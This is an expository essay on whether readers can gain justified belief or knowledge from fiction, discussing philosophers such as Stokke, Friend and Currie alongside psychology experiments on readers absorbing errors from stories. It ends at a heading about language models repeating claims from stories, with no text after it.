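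This answers the objection, but it is less clear why the division should stop at whole works. If what matters is how much of a source is invented, some parts of a novel are surely safer than others. Mantel made up nearly all of Cromwell's private conversations, but probably very few of the royal births. Stokke can say that a reader who knows this has the further evidence he asks for. But that evidence concerns subjects within a novel, and Hazlett and Mag Uidhir's similarity class also works by subject.

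### Telling when an author means it

Before Stokke's paper appeared, Friend raised the worry that a reader who believes a true sentence in a novel might easily have been wrong. The worry draws on a well-known example in which someone drives through a district full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. The driver correctly believes that it is a barn, but could easily have looked at a fake one and believed the same. Friend still concluded that readers can gain knowledge from fiction. In answer to the worry, Stock thinks that experienced readers can usually pick out the sentences an author means them to believe.

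According to Langkau (2017), in *Book Symposium*, Stock holds that a reader is justified in believing a sentence of this kind because she knows that the author intends her to believe it and takes responsibility for its truth. In her reply, Stock lists some signs that a sentence in fiction is testimony: it is declarative, concerns things that really exist, is true, and contains information the reader might conceivably use. If readers can recognise testimony from such signs, they are unlike the driver, who cannot tell the real barn from the fakes.

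One of these signs, the truth of the sentence, is of little use to a reader who wants to learn something. She can't use the truth of the sentence about the Fabians to identify it as testimony unless she already knows it is true. At most, she can notice that nearby sentences are true and take this as a sign that the author is being informative.

Langkau objects that a sentence in a novel can be non-accidentally true even if the author doesn't intend anyone to believe it. She imagines a contemporary romance set in London, whose author lives there and describes the city accurately because that is the easiest way to write, not to teach anyone about it. A reader planning a trip picks up true beliefs about London from the novel. It seems that these beliefs could be justified, but Langkau argues that on Stock's account they are not, because the author never intended to pass them on. The usefulness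 of the information isn't a sign of such an intention either, since the author couldn't have known that this reader was going to London. Langkau adds that readers have one more chance to make a mistake if they must separate the details an author vouches for from those that are merely accurate.

Stock replies that the signs tend to occur together and that none is enough alone. She admits she has not explained how readers distinguish testimony from details that an author includes for realism, but she is confident that practised readers can do it. She also questions whether they need to, since they get true beliefs either way.

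That last reply defends the reader well, but it weakens the case for testimony. If the traveller may rely on details that the author never vouched for, then her justification doesn't come from the author's word. Stock later treated such details separately. In the abstract of her 2019 article, also on PhilPeople, she distinguishes beliefs that rest on testimony from beliefs that rest on sentences that are "true in passing". According to the abstract, neither kind counts as knowledge if it is true by luck or believed by luck.

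### Permission and refusal compared

On subjects in a story's similarity class, Hazlett and Mag Uidhir's Export rule lets a reader believe what is true in the story unless she has reason to doubt it. Stokke, by contrast, holds that a reader may not believe a statement in a work of fiction unless she has further reason to trust it.

The two accounts sound like opposites, but they agree about most readers. Someone who buys *The Children's Book* generally knows that it is a historical novel, and that historical novelists tend to keep to the record about real organisations. On Hazlett and Mag Uidhir's account, she may believe the date the novel gives for the founding of the Fabian Society, because the founding is in the similarity class. On Stokke's, she may believe it because what she knows about the genre and the period defeats the defeater. Neither account supports believing what Mantel has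 Cromwell say in private. Stokke's refusal to let anyone rely on the novel alone may seem to have no practical effect, because hardly anyone reads a novel without knowing what kind it is.

Suppose a woman finds a copy of *Wolf Hall* with its cover and first few pages missing. She can tell that it is a novel about someone called Thomas Cromwell, whose name she half remembers, and she comes to believe that his father was called Walter. Stokke says that she is not justified. But as Hazlett and Mag Uidhir word their rule, her belief is warranted, because the father of a famous statesman is plausibly in the similarity class of a realistic historical novel, it is true in the story that his name was Walter, and she has no reason to doubt it.

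Stokke's verdict is better here, because the reader would have believed the name just as readily if the book had been about Thomas Cromwell as a vampire hunter. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir could add that a reader must have some reason to think the subject is in the class. Friend's more cautious version of the rule already requires something like this. But the reader would then need evidence about the novel before relying on it, as Stokke requires.

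Readers usually know a novel's genre, but the two defaults can give different answers for them too. Suppose the heroine of Langkau's romance walks from a real Underground station to a real museum in ten minutes, and the traveller plans her afternoon around that time. London's geography is plausibly in the similarity class of a realistic novel set there. If so, Hazlett and Mag Uidhir's rule permits the traveller to believe that the walk takes ten minutes, since she has no reason to doubt it.

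On Stokke's view, the traveller needs some reason to think the author did not make up the ten-minute figure. The book's genre, contemporary romance, is good evidence that the station and the museum exist, but much weaker evidence about the length of the walk, which a novelist might easily shorten so that her heroine arrives before the hero leaves. So on a strict reading of Stokke, the traveller should check a map before believing the figure, even if the author knows the walk well and gave its length correctly.

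To avoid this disagreement, Stokke could say that knowledge of the genre is enough after all, or Hazlett and Mag Uidhir could say that walking times are not in the similarity class. Choosing between these answers requires knowing how often romance novelists get such details right, and no default can settle that. The traveller might do better to read the note about the author. If she learns from it that the author lives around the corner from the museum, she has a reason independent of the genre to trust the ten-minute figure.

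## What gives a reader good reason to believe a particular claim?

If a novelist lives around the corner from a museum, a traveller can rely on the walking time she gives in her novel, even if she has no interest in teaching it to anyone. This is because people often learn from each other without being told anything. Currie and colleagues give the example of a person who sees someone leave the house with an umbrella and concludes that it is raining. Someone who has looked outside would probably leave the umbrella at home on a dry day, so taking it is a good sign of rain.

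They think a reader of *Bring Up the Bodies* may learn about Anne Boleyn's trial for treason in much this way. Mantel was probably not trying to tell her readers about the trial, since she may have assumed they already knew of it, or not cared whether they did. But she put it in the novel because it happened, and a reader who knows how historical novelists work can rely on that. The malice Mantel gives Boleyn is weaker evidence, because it could be in the novel whatever the real Boleyn was like.

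Authors can also reveal what they believe without meaning to. In *An error concerning noses*, Currie and Levinson (2017) point out that the foggy opening of *Bleak House* shows readers that Dickens thought London had fogs, even if he didn't intend to tell them so. They argue that a belief someone merely shows can give us as good a reason to believe something as a belief she states. If a friend starts running, it may be sensible to run too, although the friend wasn't trying to communicate anything.

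A reader usually can't see whether the author checked a claim against the real world, so she needs some reason to think that the author found out the facts on that point and kept to them.

### Grounds for belief

Genre is usually the first thing a reader knows about a book. It helps the reader judge whether a claim is true, because authors know what their readers expect and risk complaints if they defy it. Salman Rushdie complained that the film *Slumdog Millionaire* "piles impossibility on impossibility", and García-Carpintero thinks the complaint is understandable because the film has realist ambitions. The same complaint would be misplaced against *Alice in Wonderland*, which has no such ambitions.

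Knowing the genre also helps a reader recognise patterns that tell her nothing about the world. In 1848 Eden Warwick published *Nasology*, which claimed that the shape of a person's nose reveals their character. Part of his support came from *Oliver Twist*, where he found a "hawk-nose" on Fagin and a "fine Greek nose" on Oliver. Currie and Levinson reconstruct the reasoning he might have offered:

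1. In the world of *Oliver Twist*, noses and character are causally connected.
2. The causal connections in a realistic novel are those that the author believes in.
3. Dickens was a reliable judge of such things.
4. So noses and character really are connected.

The third step is doubtful, since Dickens probably had no expertise about noses. Currie and Levinson think the argument may fail at the first step. Dickens may have chosen noses to suit his characters without making it true in the story that noses and character are connected. Similarly, villains in old westerns wear black hats, though the West of those films has no rule about what bad men wear. Readers of detective stories expect the obvious suspect to be innocent, although the detective would be foolish to reason that way. These are habits of storytelling, and a reader can't infer from them what the author believes.

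Evidence that an author did research bears more directly on whether her claims are true, because she can't deliberately follow facts that she never found out. This evidence might come from an author's note, an interview or her previous career. It supports only her claims about the subjects she researched. If a novelist thanks a heart surgeon for reading her manuscript, that is a good reason to trust its descriptions of operations, but not its claims about hospital budgets.

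A reader can also ask whether the plot depends on the claim. Currie's rule suggests that authors are most likely to depart from the truth where this helps the story, but sometimes the plot gives them a reason to be accurate. Suppose a reader wonders whether arsenic is poisonous, and the victim in a detective story dies of it. Currie and Levinson say it is reasonable to believe the story on this point. If arsenic were harmless, readers who knew this would think the police had made a mistake, and the author would have misled them unfairly. They add that crime writers can be expected to know what is widely known about poisons. So when a plot depends on a fact, readers have more reason to believe it if knowledgeable readers would otherwise be unable to follow the story. They have reason for caution if the author could change the fact and everyone could still follow along.

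If a matter is on public record, the author could follow that record and critics can check the work against it. García-Carpintero cites a review that called *The Imitation Game*, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing, "a bizarre departure from the historical record". But such criticism usually comes after publication, and Friend (2014), in *Believing in Stories*, notes that works of fiction are rarely vetted for accuracy. Where there is no public record, readers' mistakes often go uncorrected. Some readers of Javier Marías's novel *All Souls* took it to be about his own life. In a later book he mocked them, pointing out that his nameless narrator had characteristics that he did not.

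Readers can compare a work with what they already know. For *Trust but verify?* (2024), Bartsch, Mares and colleagues interviewed 59 people in Germany about learning from films, series, novels and games. One interviewee described using details they already knew to be true to judge the rest of a work. Another stopped trusting an entire mountain film after seeing the wrong knot in a rope.

Correct details are good evidence that an author did research if a careless author would get them wrong. Suppose a viewer thinks there is an even chance that a film's makers researched climbing, and then sees a difficult knot tied correctly. If makers who did the research would get the knot right 95 per cent of the time, and others only 20 per cent, the chance that this film's makers did the research rises from 50 to about 83 per cent. But suppose she notices only that the climbers use ropes. Makers who did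 the research would always get this right, and others would do so 95 per cent of the time, so the chance rises only to about 51 per cent.

A story's agreement with a reader's opinions is much weaker evidence for its claims than its agreement with what she knows, because a novelist who shares her politics may have done no research. Yet many of the people Bartsch and colleagues interviewed said they were readier to take a story at face value if it suited their attitudes and values.

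How easily readers can check a claim matters partly because it affects how authors behave. A novelist can expect many more letters for moving a famous London museum across the river than for misdescribing the inside of a private bank. A claim that many people could easily have checked, and that nobody seems to have disputed, is therefore a little more likely to be true. The apparent lack of dispute is weak evidence if the reader wouldn't have heard of one. Checking the claim herself would give her better evidence, and if that takes only a minute, she has little reason to rely on the novel.

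### A novelist who says he is accurate

Gore Vidal's novel *Lincoln* (1984) shows Abraham Lincoln's presidency through the eyes of people around him, including his wife, his secretary John Hay and David Herold, a conspirator in his assassination. Friend's *Narrating the Truth (More or Less)* (2006) uses the novel as a test case because Vidal said explicitly that he meant to give an accurate account of the period.

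Vidal backed this up by studying the sources himself, employing a researcher to correct mistakes about facts on which historians agree, and consulting the Lincoln scholar David Herbert Donald. In an afterword, he told readers that he had invented a few minor characters, changed the dates of some events, and made up a past for Herold because little is known about his early life. But he claimed not to have altered the order of Lincoln's own activities. Lincoln is never in the same room as an invented character, and the narrator reports the private thoughts of several other people but never Lincoln's.

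A reader who knows all this has good reason to believe what the novel says about Lincoln's public acts and little reason to believe what it says about Herold's boyhood. Friend uses the case to answer the philosopher Aaron Meskin, who worries that "I read it in a novel" hardly justifies a claim to know something about Lincoln. Friend agrees, but thinks that "I read it in Gore Vidal's novel *Lincoln*" is a good justification. She adds that "I read it in a work of nonfiction" is not much of a justification either, since plenty of nonfiction is unreliable. The justification depends on the particular work: E. L. Doctorow's novel *Ragtime* also has real people in it, but Friend describes their actions as pure invention.

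Knowing about an author can give a reader reason to believe more than the genre alone would support. A reader who knows that historical novels often change small details might accept Vidal's picture of Washington as a swamp but doubt that Lincoln regularly took a laxative called Blue Mass. Lincoln did take it, so her doubt makes her miss a truth. It also does little to protect her from error, because Vidal was as careful about such details as about larger matters.

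The reader also has to notice whose opinion she is reading. The novel says that Ulysses S. Grant had gone into the saddlery business and failed. The historian Richard Current objected that Grant had only been an employee, so he couldn't have failed at the business. Vidal cited Grant's own writings to defend the remark, but also replied that it was an idle thought of Hay's rather than an assertion by Vidal himself. Friend sides with Vidal but admits that readers who don't know the technique could easily be misled. It is true in the story that Hay thought Grant had failed, but this is weaker evidence about Grant than a statement by the narrator would be.

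Friend assumes for the sake of argument that Vidal is as reliable as he claims to be, apart from his deliberate inventions. His claim alone would be modest evidence of that, because a reputation for accuracy helps sell historical novels. The involvement of the researcher and the scholar is better evidence, since they were in a position to find mistakes. Readers need evidence like this whether or not the author meant to inform them. Friend counts learning from *Lincoln* as learning from testimony, while Currie and colleagues, including Friend, doubt that learning from Mantel is. In both cases, though, the reader relies on the author to have followed the historical record.

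### Combining the grounds

A simple formula shows how these grounds work together. Let *t* be the chance that the author followed the facts on this particular point. Let *a* be the chance that the claim is true if she did, and *b* the chance that it is true if she made it up. The chance that the claim is true is then:

*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*

The numbers below are only illustrations, not measurements of how accurate novels are.

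| Claim | *t* | *a* | *b* | Chance of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public date in a historical novel | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| A medical detail in a thriller | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| A real person's private motive | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

For the date, the probability is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.92. *a* is below 1 because an author who follows her sources will sometimes repeat their mistakes. *b* is low because she could have invented many different years, and only one is right. An invented medical detail is more likely to be true by luck, since there may be only a few plausible possibilities.

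Genre, research and the needs of the plot mainly affect *t*. The state of the public record also affects *a*. If historians can't tell why someone acted as she did, an author who follows them faithfully may still get her motive wrong. Even if a reader were certain that the author had followed the evidence, the chance that the claim about her motive is true would rise only from 0.36 to 0.6 in this example. Evidence of research matters more for the medical detail. If the reader discovers that a doctor checked the thriller, and raises *t* from 0.4 to 0.9, the chance that the detail is true rises from 0.54 to 0.84.

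The formula also shows how a reader should adjust her belief when she learns that a work is fiction. Suppose she knows that an event happened in one of twenty years but has no idea which, so she gives each year a chance of 0.05. She then finds a loose page that states the year. She takes it to be from a history book and sets *t* at 0.99, which makes the chance that the stated year is correct about 0.96. Then she learns that the page is from a novel, though not what sort of novel, and lowers *t* to 0.5. The chance falls to 0.51, still far above the original 0.05. If she became certain that the author had picked the year at random, the chance would return to 0.05.

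Learning that the work is fiction removes some of the support the page gave the reader for her belief about when the event happened. This makes it an undercutting defeater rather than a rebutting one, because it is not in itself evidence that the event happened in another year.

An exception arises when authors' inventions tend to err in the same direction. If thriller writers who make up treatments usually make them work faster than real ones do, then learning that a writer made up a fast cure counts somewhat against the claim that it works that fast. But to draw this conclusion, a reader must know how such writers tend to invent, as well as that the book is fiction.

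### What the belief is for

Currie and Levinson compare a reader who believes what a detective story says about poisons to a driver whom a stranger directs to a petrol station. The driver may not know that the station is there, but he has a reasonable belief and "a rational basis for low-stakes action", since he wastes only a few minutes if he is wrong. Similarly, they do not claim that the reader always gains knowledge from the story.

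How likely a claim has to be before someone acts on it depends on what she could gain or lose. If she would gain *G* by acting on a true claim and lose *L* by acting on a false one, acting is worthwhile on average only if the chance that the claim is true is greater than *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). In a quiz where a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, this threshold is 0.5, so even the medical detail from the thriller is likely enough to use. If the possible loss is nine times the gain, the chance has to be above 0.9. If the loss is ninety-nine times the gain, the chance has to be above 0.99, and even the date from the historical novel is not likely enough.

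Suppose a doctor in the thriller says that a common painkiller is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. On the illustrative figures, the claim is almost as likely to be false as true. A reader who takes those tablets could seriously harm herself by acting on it, and she could ask a pharmacist instead. Relying on the novel becomes harder to justify the easier it is to ask. If she were somewhere remote and had to decide at once, the thriller might be the best evidence she had, but that wouldn't make the claim any more likely to be true.

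Repeating a piece of trivia is usually harmless, so a reader needs less support for it. Support matters more when someone else may act on what she says. A friend who hears from her that a painkiller is safe may assume that she learned it from a doctor. If she mentions that it comes from a thriller, the friend can decide how far to trust it.

Philosophers disagree about whether high stakes make it harder to know something, or only harder to be justified in acting on it. On either view, someone who reasonably believed a claim while reading for pleasure may need more evidence before acting on it when the stakes are high.

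### How far to trust authors

Ichino and Currie (2017), in *Truth and Trust in Fiction*, are more doubtful about relying on authors than Friend is about relying on Vidal. On their account, as García-Carpintero summarises it, a reader takes the way a work is written as a sign of what its author believes. She then has some confidence in that belief because she has some confidence that the author is right about such things. Ichino and Currie call these inferences precarious even for uncontroversial facts. The reader may misjudge what the author believes, as Warwick perhaps did with Dickens, or the author may be wrong.

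They also say that trust can make the beliefs people pass to one another more reliable in other settings, but that we can't depend on it much between author and reader. One likely reason is that a novelist doesn't know which of her sentences a reader will rely on, or for what, and most of her readers want a good story more than factual information. Someone who gives a friend directions, by contrast, knows that the friend is relying on them and will probably hear about it if the friend gets lost.

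Readers may also trust authors for bad reasons. In *Narrative transportation and the powers of fiction* (2019), Anna Ichino discusses a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a child at a shopping mall. The story seems to make some readers more inclined to think such patients dangerous. Ichino suggests that these readers may take it as a parable and trust its author to be teaching them something true. She thinks it can be rational in general to believe people one trusts, but that these readers could have chosen better whom to trust. They may have come to believe the author is trustworthy because they admired the author's power to move them, though that power is no evidence of knowledge about psychiatric patients. Psychologists call it the *halo effect* when one good quality leads people to assume others.

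Ichino and Currie think the inferences are least secure on matters of value, where there is little hope of checking independently. In Henrik Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People*, a doctor stands up to his whole town. Currie and colleagues quote Levinson's view that Ibsen wouldn't have written the play as he did unless he meant to advocate a position about the dangers of majority thinking. If so, we can tell fairly easily what Ibsen believed. But a playgoer can't look up whether Ibsen was right, and she may favour the doctor's opinions because she likes the doctor.

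Similar doubts apply to what fiction suggests about subtle psychology. Henry James's *The Golden Bowl* traces how a father and daughter come to an understanding. Many readers admire James for his insight, but Currie and colleagues say we seem to have no way to check whether real people would behave like this. They also think James's difficult late style may take up the attention readers need to judge whether the events are plausible, though they note that this idea is controversial.

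However, Ichino and Currie also point out that people rarely change each other's moral views by argument alone, even outside fiction. A reader can at least put a novel down and think, which is harder to do with a persuasive speaker in the room. García-Carpintero says that Ichino, Currie and Friend all hold that readers who are vigilant enough can be justified in beliefs they take from fiction, and that these beliefs can count as knowledge.

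### How audiences check

Bartsch and colleagues' interviews with 59 people show what such vigilance can look like. Twenty-nine came from the general public, 15 worked in fields that often appear on screen, such as medicine, the police and the law, and 15 were people whose jobs involve finding out or passing on facts, such as scientists, teachers and journalists.

Most interviewees knew that their first impression of realism was a poor guide to the truth. A story felt real to them when the acting was good, the plot was coherent or they cared about the characters, none of which shows that a claim in it is true. To judge accuracy, they often relied on the maker's reputation or on someone else's judgement. One expected a film about Vietnam by Oliver Stone to be more thoroughly researched than most. Another trusted Frederick Forsyth's thrillers because Forsyth had been a journalist and, the interviewee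 said, an MI6 agent. A third listened to colleagues who had worked as correspondents in the United States discuss how true to life the political drama *House of Cards* was. Fewer people described checking particular facts, though one regularly consulted reference books and scientific publications.

Bartsch and colleagues argue that relying on other people can be as rational as checking for oneself. Accepting a doctor's diagnosis is usually wiser than diagnosing oneself. Similarly, a viewer who has good reason to think a source is an expert can rely on it for many claims. But the source must actually be an expert, not just seem like one to the viewer. The former correspondents meet this condition better than the film stars do. One interviewee treated the choice of actors as a very good indicator, reasoning that some knowledgeable actors would never appear in a bad film. An actor's judgement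 of a script may be some evidence of its quality, but it is poor evidence that the medicine or history in it is right.

These practices partly answer Ichino and Currie. A viewer who asks a former correspondent about *House of Cards* no longer has to trust the writers alone. But they work best for facts that somebody else can know. They help much less in deciding whether Ibsen was right about majorities, since a friend who agrees with him may have been moved by the same play.

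Most of those interviewed did not routinely consult other people or sources either. Doing so took motivation and access to someone who knew, and some people said they were content to stay unsure. Lay people and experts described similar methods, but Bartsch and colleagues think the experts' conclusions were probably better because experts had better sources and knew more to begin with. The researchers deliberately recruited more experts than a representative sample would contain, and they did not test whether anyone's conclusions were correct.

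## Are readers careful enough to gain knowledge this way?

The people Bartsch and colleagues interviewed mostly knew that a story can feel realistic without being accurate, but people may not act on this knowledge while reading. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have planted errors in short stories and then asked readers about the real world, and the readers have often repeated the errors.

### Why credulity matters even when the belief is true

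Suppose a traveller believes every station clock he sees. He looks at one that works and forms a true belief about the time. If it had been half an hour earlier, the clock would have shown that time and he would have believed it. But he would have trusted a stopped clock just as readily. Whether he knows the time seems to depend partly on how many of the station's clocks have stopped.

Suppose a reader would have believed anything Mantel wrote about Anne Boleyn. The reader's belief about Anne's trial depends on the facts only because Mantel was careful. Philosophers who consider only how this fact led to this belief may say that the reader knows it. Those who ask how reliably the reader forms beliefs in general will want to know what else the reader reads, and whether the reader believes all of it.

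Some invented figures illustrate how much a reader's selectivity matters. If 90 per cent of the background claims in her novels are true and she believes them all, 90 per cent of the beliefs she forms are true. If she instead believes 80 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones, that figure rises to about 97 per cent. When only half the claims are true, the credulous reader is right half the time and the selective one 80 per cent of the time. Credulity therefore lowers a reader's accuracy slightly when authors are careful and greatly when they are careless. The experiments provide evidence about how selective readers are.

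### Facts and errors in short stories

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing real-world information, some of it wrong, and took a general knowledge test after a short delay. People who had read a correct answer in a story were more likely to give it, whether the fact was obscure or fairly well known, and those who had read an error were more likely to repeat it. Reading the stories repeatedly made the effect stronger.

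Participants knew they were using the stories. Yet reading a claim in a story also made them more likely to think they had known it before the experiment, even when it was an error that people who hadn't read the story rarely gave. Readers who think they already knew a claim have no reason to ask whether the story was a good source for it.

Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tested whether warning readers would reduce the errors they picked up from stories. They used four stories that each referred to eight facts, half of them correctly. In one version of a story, a character calls a sextant the main tool for navigating by the stars, and in another he says this of a compass. Some participants heard before reading that fiction writers often take liberties with facts, and others heard this after reading, just before the test. Both groups made fewer mistakes overall than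 people who had no warning, but they repeated the errors from the stories just as often.

In a second experiment, Marsh and Fazio warned everyone and gave some participants much simpler texts, which should have left them more attention for spotting errors. This did not help either. In a third, making participants look for errors after every sentence did help, but according to a summary by Dreyer (2013) on the blog OnFiction, they still went on to repeat about 5 per cent of the errors they had noticed. Dreyer concludes that we seem to switch off our critical capacities when we read fiction. The third experiment suggests a milder conclusion, since participants could find many of the errors once they had to look, although readers don't normally stop to check each sentence of a novel.

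The last section suggested that a reader can judge a story partly by comparing it with what she already knows. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, found that people often fail to do this. They asked participants general knowledge questions, and two weeks later gave them stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, participants gave some of these errors in answer to questions they had previously got right, even ones they had answered with the highest level of confidence. The effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they had not.

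This shows that a reader can have all the knowledge she needs to reject a claim and still not use it. She may not have lost the correct answer for good, since someone who writes "Franklin" in a quiz might well correct herself if a friend looked surprised.

### Does the label "fiction" put readers on guard?

Stokke thinks a statement's appearance in a work of fiction is a reason to doubt it. If readers treated it that way, they should be harder to persuade when they think a text is fiction. In 1999, Deborah Prentice and Richard Gerrig reported an experiment with the opposite result. According to Steglich-Petersen's *Fictional Persuasion and the Nature of Belief*, two groups read the same text, labeled "fiction" for one group and "journalism" for the other, and the group that thought it was fiction was more persuaded. Perhaps people question a text more when they think it is journalism.

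Melanie Green and Timothy Brock got a different result in 2000 with the story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child at a shopping mall. They told one group that it was a short story and that any resemblance to real people was coincidental, and told the other that it came from a newspaper (described in Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti, *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, 2017). Afterwards the two groups were equally inclined to agree with claims such as that malls are unsafe. This was true even among participants who correctly remembered what they had been told about the story's source.

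The label made no difference in this experiment, but participants who said they had pictured the events vividly and been mentally involved in the story agreed more with what it implied. People who already thought malls were dangerous might have found the story more gripping, so Green and Brock asked another fifty people for their opinions five to nine weeks before they read it. Those opinions did not predict how absorbed these readers became. Still, something else about them could explain both the absorption and the agreement. Green later tried to raise or lower absorption by telling people how to read, but the instructions had no effect on it.

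One experiment found fiction more persuasive than journalism, and the other found no difference. Neither found that readers discounted a claim because it came from fiction. But the mall study measured opinions about how dangerous and unjust the world is, and people might use the fiction label differently when judging a fact such as the date of an event.

In 1997 Prentice, Gerrig and Daniel Bailis found that students accepted false statements from a story set at another university but not from one set at their own. That could have meant that readers check more when they know the setting. Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, repeated the experiment three times. Each time the stories changed what students believed, but the setting made no difference, so this evidence of vigilance has not held up.

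### Two weeks later

Readers might believe a story's false claims at first and reject them later. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested 81 people in Cologne. Fifty-eight read a 19-page story about a kidnapping, in which the characters discuss sixteen matters of fact and get eight of them wrong. The story had two versions, so half its readers read that exercise strengthens the heart and lungs, and the other half read that it weakens them. The remaining 23 people read an unrelated story. Half the participants rated their agreement with statements about these matters on a nine-point scale immediately after reading, and the other half did so two weeks later.

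The table gives the readers' average agreement with the truth, compared with that of people who had read the unrelated story.

| What the story claimed | Asked straight away | Asked after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| A falsehood | −0.34 | −0.61 |

Reading a truth made no reliable difference, presumably because most people already believed that exercise is good for them. Reading a falsehood did, and the gap between the two rows grew from 0.34 to 0.76. Appel and Richter call this a *sleeper effect*, in which a message becomes more persuasive with time. They propose that people forget where a claim came from sooner than they forget the claim, so they stop discounting it for being fiction. They did not test this explanation, but they suggest reminding people of the source to see whether the effect disappears.

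There is better evidence that the errors can last for two weeks than that they grow. Appel and Richter tested different people at the two delays, with only 29 readers of the kidnapping story in each group, so they did not track how any one person's beliefs changed. Psychologists have also had trouble reproducing sleeper effects in other settings. Steglich-Petersen reports that in the 2003 experiments by Marsh and colleagues, fiction's effect on people's answers was weaker after a delay, and after a week it was strongest for questions they had already answered once.

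A shift of 0.61 on a nine-point scale could mean that a few readers changed their minds completely or that many became slightly less sure. A reader whose answer shifted that much could still think she ought to exercise.

### Stories that people know do not apply

In all these experiments, participants had to work out which claims were false. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, removed that difficulty. They recruited 1,500 people online and asked them to estimate what percentage of analysts' evaluations of an imaginary company were positive. Each participant saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad. For some companies the verdict came alone, and for others it came with a short story that supported it. Participants earned more for accurate estimates.

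At first, participants knew only that there was an even chance that the information concerned a different company. For half of the companies, they then learned that it did, so a rational person would ignore the information. Participants nearly did so when they had seen only a verdict, which still moved their estimates by about 1 percentage point. When a story had accompanied the verdict, their estimates were still off by 4.2 points. The difference persisted in a version where participants knew the information was irrelevant before they saw it. About a third of the average effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

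The "false" stories that Musolff and colleagues used were brief business reports, not literary fiction, and they explicitly told people to disregard them. Novelists give readers less help than that. When the researchers used stories that made the company look neither good nor bad, the extra effect disappeared. If this result carries over to novels, there is more reason to worry about portraits of people than about dates and customs. For example, a reader who knows that Mantel invented Boleyn's malice may still come away thinking a little worse of Boleyn.

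### Are these beliefs at all?

A person can accept a claim during a quiz without believing it. If the participants did only that, the stories neither gave them false beliefs nor taught them anything. The weaker effects after a delay in Marsh and colleagues' experiments might suggest this kind of temporary acceptance. Steglich-Petersen cites Friend's reply that participants' answers lasted better when researchers tested the same people both immediately and later, which makes the decline look like ordinary forgetting. He also mentions that some philosophers deny that people can strictly believe evaluative statements, such as that the world is unjust. That doubt doesn't apply to claims about sextants, and he is willing to assume that the participants formed real beliefs.

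Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti also think that these are beliefs, and that they are a problem for a well-known theory of belief, which holds that believing something involves aiming to believe the truth. The theory explains why someone who wonders whether to believe that mental illness is contagious immediately asks whether it *is* contagious, since nothing else would settle the matter. But people form most beliefs without wondering about them first. To cover those, Steglich-Petersen had proposed that all beliefs are at least weakly regulated for truth, either by the believer's intentions or by mechanisms she is unaware of.

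Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti reply that beliefs from fiction do not meet even this weak condition, because people form them after being told that the text is fiction and may contain errors. They also reject the suggestion that these readers aim at truth by taking the author's word for things, arguing that the experiments do not meet the conditions for justified belief in testimony.

Steglich-Petersen's defence relies on biological function. We have hearts because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so pumping blood is the heart's function, even though some hearts fail to do it. A system can even fail in a regular way and keep its function. A straight stick half under water looks bent, and people who don't correct for this believe it is bent, yet nobody concludes that eyesight has some purpose other than getting things right. He thinks the beliefs people pick up from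 stories may be mistakes of the same kind.

Steglich-Petersen may well be right about the nature of belief, but that would not make readers more reliable. He accepts that belief formation in these experiments "systematically fails to be truth-sensitive". Someone who thinks the stick is bent is still wrong, even though she is using a system whose function is to produce true beliefs. He also sets aside readers who deliberately work out which of an author's claims they can rely on, so this dispute is not about them.

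### Friend's challenge

The experiments in *Believing in Stories* suggest that readers are not careful. For some kinds of information, they are at least as likely to believe fiction as non-fiction. Friend thinks this casts more doubt on learning facts from fiction than the standard objections do, because those concern the texts and a reader can answer them by being careful. Even good evidence of Mantel's research doesn't help a reader who would have formed the belief without it, like the viewer who would have believed a cartoon about CPR.

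Friend replies by appealing to the competences people exercise when they read fiction, drawing on work by the philosophers Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa. Sosa compares a believer to an archer. A shot may hit the target because of the archer's skill or because a gust of wind carried it there. Similarly, a belief counts as knowledge if it is true because of the believer's competence and not by luck. A skilled archer can still miss on a bad day, and a competent reader can likewise be taken in by some stories and gain knowledge from others.

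This reply works only to the extent that readers have such a competence, and most of the experiments were poorly suited to detecting one. The researchers put plausible errors into realistic stories, often as many errors as truths, and told participants little about the author. A participant who read that sailors navigate by the stars with a compass had little to help her judge whether to believe it. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir's rule might even allow her to believe it, since a realistic sea story should plausibly match reality about equipment, and she may have had no reason to doubt the claim. Stokke's account would not allow it. But a person who knew that Edison invented the light bulb and then wrote "Franklin" is at fault on both accounts.

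A better test is whether readers believe less when a story gives them less reason to. In 2014 the psychologist David Rapp and colleagues found that people relied less on errors from stories with unrealistic settings, such as fantasy, than on errors from realistic ones. Friend needs this kind of selectiveness, but it is crude. It could lead readers to trust *Bring Up the Bodies* more than a fantasy novel, but it wouldn't help them tell Mantel from a novelist who did no research, or the trial in her book from the malice. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) proposes a model in which several mental mechanisms, including memory for where a claim came from and reasoning about its content, mostly keep fact and fiction apart, though readers still take some fiction as fact.

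Being a thoughtful person does not seem to be enough. Appel and Richter measured how much their participants enjoyed thinking hard, and those who enjoyed it most were no better protected against the false claims than the rest. Marsh and Fazio's participants, though, did better when they stopped to check. The experiments therefore cast doubt on whether readers gain knowledge when they accept claims without checking, as most people probably do most of the time. They do not show that a reader lacks knowledge when she stops to consider a particular claim and believes it because she has good reason to trust the author on that subject.

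Such a reader could have accepted a dozen other claims from the same novel without thinking. Her carelessness is a reason to doubt those claims, but not necessarily the one she checked. Friend's reply is harder to apply to a reader who never stops to check and relies on a trained sense of which details novelists get right. If that sense would have rejected the same claim in a less careful book, her belief may be knowledge even though she cannot say why she trusts it. The experiments give her some reason to doubt that her sense is that good.

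## When is it a mistake for a language model to repeat a claim from a story?

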